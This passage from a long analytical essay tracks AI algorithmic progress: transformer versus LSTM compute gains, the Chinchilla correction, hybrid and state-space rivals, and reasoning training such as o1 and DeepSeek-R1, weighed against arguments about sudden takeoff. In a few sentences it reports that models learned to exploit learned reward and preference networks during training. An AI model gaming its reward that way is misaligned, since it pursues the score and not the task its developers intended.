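In each attention layer, the original transformer ran eight of these calculations side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. A small ordinary network then processed each token separately. Six layers processed the input sentence and six more produced the translation. Because attention doesn't account for word order, the transformer also added a code for each token's position.

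No token's update depends on another token's update in the same layer, so a chip can process a whole training sentence at once. The correct translation is already available during training, so the network can be trained to predict every word of it simultaneously, with the later words hidden from each position. When it writes a new translation, it still produces one token at a time. Attention also compares every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, although these took little compute for single sentences.

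### Old parts in a new combination

Most of the transformer's parts existed before 2017. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that attention raised scores by up to 5.0 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The transformer also used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, and layer normalization, a 2016 technique that keeps signals in a manageable range. Other groups had already used self-attention for summarizing and reading comprehension, and some had replaced recurrence with convolution so that translation networks could train in parallel.

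Vaswani and colleagues' new step was to drop recurrence and convolution altogether and rely on attention to connect the tokens. Their results compare with the best earlier ones as follows:

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training operations, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single network | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Best earlier group of networks | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
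| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The small transformer beat the best earlier German result with about a twenty-third of the compute. But the large one improved translation quality by only about two points, less than Luong and colleagues had gained by adding attention to a recurrent network. This comparison is rough because the starting points were different. Someone following translation scores in 2017 would have seen good progress, but nothing close to a leap from weak to very strong.

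### The 22,000-fold estimate

Researchers usually compare two training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated such gains from the scores of about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms have the same effect as steady growth in parameters and data. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

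Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive because their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so they attributed most of the improvement to increased compute.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of only 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That is equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute.

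The low figure probably comes partly from the formula's assumption that a transformer lowers the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Under that assumption, the estimated gain was 6.6 at 10^22 operations and still only 7.2 at 10^25. If the transformer's real advantage grew with compute, that growth would tend to appear in the formula as progress over time, as if researchers had kept finding new improvements.

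### An advantage that grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for those improvements by experiment. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Compute-equivalent gain |
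|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW training method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of the original ones | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the formula applied inside each unit) | 1.17 |
| Choice of schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

Even these gains don't fully add to one another. Gundlach and colleagues built an imitation of the 2017 design by reverting four components together. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was measured at 1.33 times. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part from a finished system can therefore exaggerate that part's contribution, which is a reason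 to be careful with arguments that a component is decisive because a system fails without it.

The comparison with LSTMs came out very differently. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, subtracted 1.9 from the loss as the part no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest, with *C* as the number of training operations:

Transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

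Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM, so the gap keeps widening. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017, by extrapolation, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. According to the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by

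10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

The imitation 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. So the later design changes somewhat reduced the compute needed for training at every scale, while the original switch from LSTMs changed how fast models improve with compute.

Extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the total gain over an LSTM comes to 3,360:

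| Source | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | about 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

Logarithms are appropriate because the gains multiply. A single design change accounts for eight and a half of the nearly twelve doublings. Most of the last row is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other research.

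The calculation also changes the meaning of the eight-month trend. A series of ever larger transformers using the same algorithm seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but gains nothing when compared with an older transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, concludes that progress in the core learning algorithm consisted of the transformer and perhaps another factor of ten since 2018. The essay counts better data, longer inputs and new kinds of training separately.

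### The Chinchilla correction

The second-largest gain came from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' rule for using extra compute, which favored a larger model over more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase both about equally, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. They trained a model this way and called it Chinchilla.

Researchers later traced the mistake to the small size of the earlier models, a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training, and the omission of some parameters from the count. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the better rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but by 3.7 at their 2023 budget and about 18 at 10^24. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training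 runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

Ho and colleagues give a lower estimate, a two- to fourfold saving for the largest models of their time. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the same research, equates this with 8 to 16 months of progress. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule, so the historical effect is less certain than the calculated saving.

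### How reliable is the 352?

The experiments used very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. A loss of 5.3 is also very poor, because it means a typical probability of 0.5% for the right token.

The result depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed and made that difference 25% larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In their conference abstract, the total was 6,930 instead of 3,360. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

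The transformer's share might also be overestimated because other gains grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites one estimate that mixture-of-experts models gain a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that they gain a factor of 20 at 10^20.

Other features of the comparison probably understate the transformer's advantage. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. The comparison also counts operations rather than hours, so it leaves out the time transformers save by training in parallel.

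The finding that the transformer's benefit grows with scale seems more secure than any estimate of its exact size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already listed the transformer as an advance whose benefits depend on compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity tests, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together always accounted for most of the gain. A factor of several hundred by 2023 is a reasonable central estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

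### Could another design have done the same?

Premise 3 is that nothing can substitute for the missing principle. LSTMs were a poor substitute, but since about 2023 researchers have developed much better ones. State-space models such as Mamba compress the text into a summary of fixed size, as recurrent networks do, but the rule for updating the summary is simple enough that chips can process a whole text in parallel during training.

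*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared models with about 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 answered 29% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, barely better than guessing, while the transformer got 46%. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was only 1.4 points, and Mamba-2 was ahead on the average of five other common tests. But it was still poor at looking up numbers in a phone book in its input, because it compresses what it reads into a fixed-size summary that can't keep every entry, whereas a transformer can go back to the original tokens.

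The best design in the study was a hybrid that used attention in only 4 of its 56 layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

A modernized LSTM has also caught up with transformers on loss. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Their recurrent design reached a lower loss than transformers given the same compute, across a range of almost five orders of magnitude. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, and several work for a company that develops xLSTM, so an independent replication would be useful. Loss is also an easy test for recurrent designs, because it is a poor measure of whether a model can recall a particular detail.

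In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made one of the closest large-scale comparisons. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in an existing 7-billion-parameter transformer with modern recurrent layers. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on the 57-subject test with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. In smaller controlled experiments, they found no statistically reliable difference in scaling exponents between transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models. They projected that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

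Merrill and colleagues also tested why the two kinds of layer work well together. In one task, a model had to follow a long series of changes to the variables in a short program. Transformers' accuracy fell quickly as the series got longer, while recurrent models stayed almost perfect. In another, a model had to retrieve one item from a long list, and the results were reversed. Hybrids did well at both tasks and at a third that combined them.

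Theorists disagree about how general this benefit is. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that on one task, applying a series of functions, even an enormous number of extra linear-attention layers (simple relatives of these recurrent layers) adds very little. The type of recurrent layer seems to matter. Merrill and colleagues used one that can reverse stored information as well as let it fade. When they removed the ability to reverse it, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version of the combined task fell to 57%.

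Developers have begun to adopt hybrids. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 among the models that keep full attention in only a minority of layers. Those layers are still essential. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), attention retrieves information in hybrids, while the other layers help form the query that determines what it retrieves.

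So by 2026 a good language model needed much less attention than the original transformer had. This weakens premise 3, but the rivals borrow from the transformer's design. The recurrent layers in Merrill and colleagues' hybrid also use queries, keys and values, and xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with small ordinary networks, as a transformer does. These models show that attention in every layer is unnecessary, but they are little evidence of how soon anyone would have built them if the transformer had never existed.

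### The five premises applied

The transformer supports premise 1, that a few general principles account for most of intelligence, better than most examples in the history of AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether the value of insights is spread over many small ones or concentrated in a few. That value seems to have been highly concentrated for training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and the transformer later worked well for images and many other kinds of data. But efficiency at predicting text is only part of intelligence, and the transformer relied on several earlier inventions that this accounting leaves out.

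Premise 2, that a principle is still undiscovered, was true in 2016 only in a weak sense. Researchers already had attention and most of the transformer's other parts. The missing idea was largely that a network could translate well using attention without recurrence or convolution, which nobody had yet shown.

The transformer doesn't meet the strict version of premise 3, even ignoring later rivals, because more compute could have replaced it. Computing budgets double about every six months, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. At that rate, a 77-fold advantage in 2017 equals about three years of growth, and a 352-fold advantage in 2023 equals about four. Both are well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. However, a training run that cost $10 million with a transformer in 2023 would have cost about $3.5 billion with an LSTM, and the resulting model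 might still have handled long texts badly.

Premise 4, that the insight works at nearly full strength from the start, holds surprisingly well for the design itself. In small models, the imitation 2017 transformer was within a factor of 1.33 of the modern one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this history as modest support for a sudden takeoff, because it suggests that researchers who find the right approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. The essay predicts that a new approach will eventually replace language models and improve very quickly. It calls such analogies weak evidence, and the argument leaves out later work on data and long inputs, which probably contributed a great deal.

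The transformer's abilities developed much more slowly than its design, mainly because of compute. GPT-3 used about 14,000 times as many operations as the large translation transformer of 2017. But premise 5, that the hardware is already plentiful, was closer to the truth than this suggests. By Gwern's figures, DeepMind used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero in 2017 as OpenAI later used on GPT-3. A company could have trained a very large transformer within a year or so of the discovery if it had known it was worthwhile and had gathered enough text. Nobody knew that it was, so developers enlarged their models in steps, and outsiders saw several years of rapid improvement instead of one leap.

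This history partly supports both sides of the 2021 exchange. Christiano guessed that the transformer was a significant but not huge improvement, which is about right for 2017. But the transformer's advantage has grown since then, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that a decisive technology might show its strength mainly as people scale it up.

If another idea of this kind is still undiscovered, its first effect could be larger, because someone could try it immediately with far more compute than anyone used in 2017. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if researchers found it years later. But Forethought also argues that such ideas get harder to miss as budgets grow. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM in 2026, so researchers could hardly have overlooked the design until then. Bostrom's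 version of the key insight argument requires the insight to stay undiscovered for a long time while everything else is developed, which is less likely for an idea whose advantage grows with compute.

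## 2024 to 2026: was reasoning training such an insight?

The transformer's advantage became clear over several years, as developers enlarged their models. Reasoning training, the other strong candidate for a key insight, seemed to arrive all at once. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts instead of giving it examples to imitate. The company published test results but few details of the method. The clearest public account of this kind of training came four months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

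### How the training works

DeepSeek started with a base model, a network trained only to predict text. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company gave this model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its working.
2. A program checks every final answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (A further reward encourages the model to keep its working separate from its answer.)
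3. The program compares each reward with the group's average:

 advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

4. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

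The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including a correct one. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, that chance is 0.16%.

DeepSeek didn't grade R1-Zero's reasoning steps. It also avoided using a second neural network to score the model's output, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training. Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learned from its own automatically scored attempts, but it didn't search through a tree of possible moves.

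Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it how.

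Accuracy and answer length both jumped after training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. A sharp rise in ability can thus come from raising a limit on an existing method.

### What o1 could do

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI had released that May. These are the scores with one attempt per question:

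| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

Someone who followed only the AIME would have seen AI go from failing nearly every problem to solving three-quarters of them. Scores on the 57-subject test barely changed, partly because GPT-4o already answered most of the test's questions correctly. OpenAI also reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with the compute used for training and for answering, so the gap in the table depends partly on how much compute OpenAI chose to use for each.

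### Precursors and imitators

Most of the ideas behind o1 were already public. In 2022 researchers at Google popularized chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained a separate model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. DeepSeek researchers described the group-average method in February 2024, seven months before o1.

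People in neighboring fields recognized the approach immediately. Jason Rute called it "very reminiscent of the approaches which work for formal theorem proving" in Floris van Doorn's thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean. He meant the combination of extra computation when answering with self-improvement through reinforcement learning.

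One of the precursors, a model that judged individual steps, also turned out to be unnecessary. R1-Zero reached about the same AIME score as o1 without one.

DeepSeek released R1, a more polished relative of R1-Zero, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview and 142.7 for the full o1, which came out in December 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests to produce the index, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The first model from outside OpenAI to score higher than o1 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three and a half months after o1's release.

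OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users, partly to protect its advantage, but this worked for only a few months. Its real lead was longer, because it must have had the method for some time before announcing it. DeepSeek's work was also not fully independent, because its base model had learned from web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek said it hadn't added these on purpose. Even so, the lead was shorter than the year or two that Kokotajlo estimated for GPT-3. This fits Christiano's expectation that a crowded, well-funded industry makes it hard for one company to stay far ahead.

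### Did progress speed up?

The most careful test of whether reasoning models changed the trend is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the time horizon calculated by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (on a logarithmic scale);
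- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data, checking its predictions for the next six months, then adding another data point and repeating the process. This penalizes a flexible curve that matches the past but predicts badly.

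On the first three measures, the separate lines did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best and there was no sign of acceleration.

Epoch AI suggested that WeirdML differs because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained models for. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers had tried to improve their models. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in other subjects.

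The study is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence of the cause. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. Around the same time, developers also began using more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning in general, so the data can't isolate one cause.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

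An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to contradict this account. It found that progress had sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, but its best estimate for when the change happened was April 2024, five months before o1 was released. The 90% range for that date ended in August 2024, also before the release.

This is probably because the analysis required the old and new lines to meet. On the day o1-preview appeared, Epoch AI's later line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. The lines differ in slope by about 7.8 points a year, so extending the reasoning line backwards makes them cross 0.6 years earlier, around February 2024. If there was a jump in September, a method that doesn't allow jumps would date the change too early. This removes most of the conflict over the date, but it doesn't prove that reasoning training caused the change.

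### How large was the jump?

The index allows a rough calculation. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best model without reasoning training, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2:

(142.7 − 135.2) / 6 points a year = 1.25 years

The two models came out within a week of each other, so there is almost no elapsed time to subtract. If we start instead from the last record before o1-preview, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet set in June 2024 with 130 points, the gain is 12.7 points, or 2.1 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the half-year that passed leaves 1.6 years. Either way, the jump is far below the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity.

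The scores are uncertain, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash's, which has a 90% range of 124 to 137. But even a score of 124 would mean a jump of only about three years.

METR's time horizon shows hardly any jump. In the figures Epoch AI published with its earlier analysis, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling about every eight months. Eight weeks later, o1 reached 39.2 minutes, a gain that would have taken about three months at the earlier rate. These estimates are also very uncertain, but they suggest that o1's sudden advantage on exams didn't immediately carry over to longer software tasks.

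The faster trend after o1 mattered more than the jump. By June 2026, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, a gap equal to nearly three years of progress at the old rate. The gap is large, but it built up over almost two years, while developers were also spending more on everything else.

### New ability or hidden ability?

DeepSeek concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that such training doesn't give a model any fundamentally new way to reason.

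Their evidence comes from letting models try many times. A problem counts as solved at *k* attempts if at least one of the attempts is right. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But if each model had 256 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the base model would average 96% and the trained model only 50%.

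Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better when given one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of one set of science and mathematics problems than its trained version. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could.

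Lucky guesses could explain such results, so Yue and colleagues read the written reasoning for some of the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 difficult school mathematics problems that a base model had solved, at least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout. They also found that the base model assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

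By contrast, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions could solve more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts, presumably because the stronger model's solutions contained methods the base model lacked.

Other researchers got different results. A team at the chip company Nvidia reported that much longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can go beyond their base models if the training problems come in a suitable order.

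Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can either lower or raise a model's score when it has many attempts at each question. They trained Qwen and Gemma models of 14 and 12 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test question. Most often, a trained model did better with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

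Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies each Qwen model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that never appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 answers.

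This is weak evidence that the strategy was new to the model. If the base model used binary search 2% of the time, there would be a 72% chance that none of 16 answers used it. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, changing how often a system picks each of its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves. So a wider range doesn't by itself prove that training created a new strategy.

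Yue and colleagues seem to be right about most of the short training runs they studied. Their results are less informative about the leading models of 2026, which companies trained for much longer. The researchers left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. A base model also probably could not have solved, within a thousand tries, the long-open mathematical problems that models with reasoning training had solved by late 2026.

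The distinction between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one also blurs when the starting probability is tiny. A model that can produce any text has some chance of producing a correct proof, and training that raises this chance from one in a trillion to one in two has, for practical purposes, created an ability. More useful questions are how many attempts the base model would need and whether anyone could recognize the correct one.

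If reasoning training mostly draws out existing ability, then that ability had been building up in base models, undetected by ordinary tests, and a new method made some of it usable quickly and with little compute. This is close to the situation Bostrom described, in which nearly everything is ready before the last idea is found, but it also limits how much the method can improve a given model. If the training creates new ability, the limit is less clear, and the method is more like AlphaZero's self-play, which started from random moves.

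### How the gains scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on how reasoning training improves with compute. They found that accuracy on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the accuracy at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the training compute, *C*_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. For example, if *B* is 1, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at *C*_mid, 52% with four times that compute and 58% with sixteen times.

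In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. Most of the design choices they tested changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Larger models had higher ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer also raised the estimated ceiling, from 52% to 61%, by removing small mismatches between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model on them.

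That fix shows how a dull technical detail can matter as much as an idea, like the batch normalization in Yudkowsky's example. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe combined eight existing methods and added no new ones, which fits Hanson's picture of many modest contributions better than the picture of one large insight.

It is less certain that the ceiling exists at the scale of the leading models. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same gain, without limit. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used to fit them. With almost twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the unlimited formula, while the one trained on mathematics and programming leveled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

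### Tasks that are hard to check

Like AlphaGo Zero's method, reasoning training needs a reliable way to judge results, which most paid work lacks. It could still produce general AI if skills learned on checkable problems carried over to everything else, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but didn't prefer it for some language tasks. Accuracy on science questions also rose unevenly from GPT-4o to o1, by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology, which probably depends more on knowing facts.

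DeepSeek's results at successive stages of training show a similar limit. After the model had learned from a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%. On two tests of how well people would like its answers, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. These scores reached 87.6 and 92.3 only after DeepSeek added training on general writing and rewards from models of human preferences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could use preference rewards because earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning. Even then, DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them.

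Programming work is easy to check in principle, but the checks can be slow. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on large software tasks because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's ordinary model.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but its effect on other subjects depended on the model. Training on the same problems often made one of the two models, Qwen and Gemma, better at other subjects and the other worse. An earlier study by Maggie Huan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to other subjects better than imitating written solutions does. The two findings are compatible, because reinforcement learning can transfer better than imitation and still transfer unreliably.

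These experiments used fairly small models and narrow training. Leading developers train on a wide variety of tasks, and can make many tasks that seem uncheckable partly checkable. Progress is also hard to measure on work that is hard to grade, so a lack of measured improvement on such work is weaker evidence than a lack of improvement in mathematics would be.

### The five premises applied

Reasoning training moderately supports premise 1, that a few general principles account for most of intelligence. The same short procedure improved models' performance in mathematics, programming and physics, and nobody had to write down how to reason in any of them. But the base model supplied the knowledge and at least the beginnings of the reasoning, and the weak transfer to other tasks suggests that the procedure is less general than the transformer.

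Under premise 2, a principle is still undiscovered. Before September 2024, the public had almost all of the method for reasoning training, including the two-year-old STaR, but lacked proof that simple rewards for correct answers would work so well on a strong language model. The idea probably needed a better base model to become powerful, since a model learns almost nothing this way if it almost never succeeds. If so, better models were part of the important change between 2022 and 2024, along with what researchers learned.

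The evidence counts most heavily against premise 3, that nothing can substitute for the missing principle. Where a program can check answers, one substitute is to let the base model try many times and keep a correct attempt. On one of Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, a base model with 256 attempts scored over 40 points higher than any of six trained versions with one attempt. Training still has an advantage, because repeated attempts take a lot of computation and don't help if nobody can tell which one is right. Ordinary progress was another substitute. In February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview's release, an updated Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning training matched o1-preview's score on Epoch AI's index, though by then Gemini's developers might have learned something from reasoning models.

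Premise 4, that the insight works at nearly full strength when someone first finds it, clearly fails. In OpenAI's own results from September 2024, o1-preview solved 45% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 137 to 162 over the next 21 months. Much of that rise had other causes, but reasoning training also expanded. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

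Premise 5, that the hardware and data are already plentiful, fits reasoning training better than it fit the transformer. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek used to train the base model. Any company with a good base model could run that much training, which helps explain why imitators caught up so quickly.

Developers could increase this training faster than their total budgets for only a limited time. Starting from 3.75%, it could grow about 27-fold before it cost as much as training the base model. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimated that the share had reached about 10% for o3 and between 10% and 100% for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. So developers had probably used up much of this room for growth within a year of o1, and further growth would need larger budgets, better efficiency or less spending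 on the base model.

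## 2022 to 2026: how much progress came from ideas and how much from compute

The transformer and reasoning training stand out in hindsight, so judging progress by them alone could make large ideas look more important than they are. A fuller account would divide all recent gains among extra compute, small improvements and large ideas. If the scaling hypothesis is right, most of the gains should come from compute. If the many-components view is right, ideas should contribute a lot, but no single idea should matter much. If progress depends on key insights, a few ideas should account for most of the gains that compute doesn't explain.

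### A formula for 809 models

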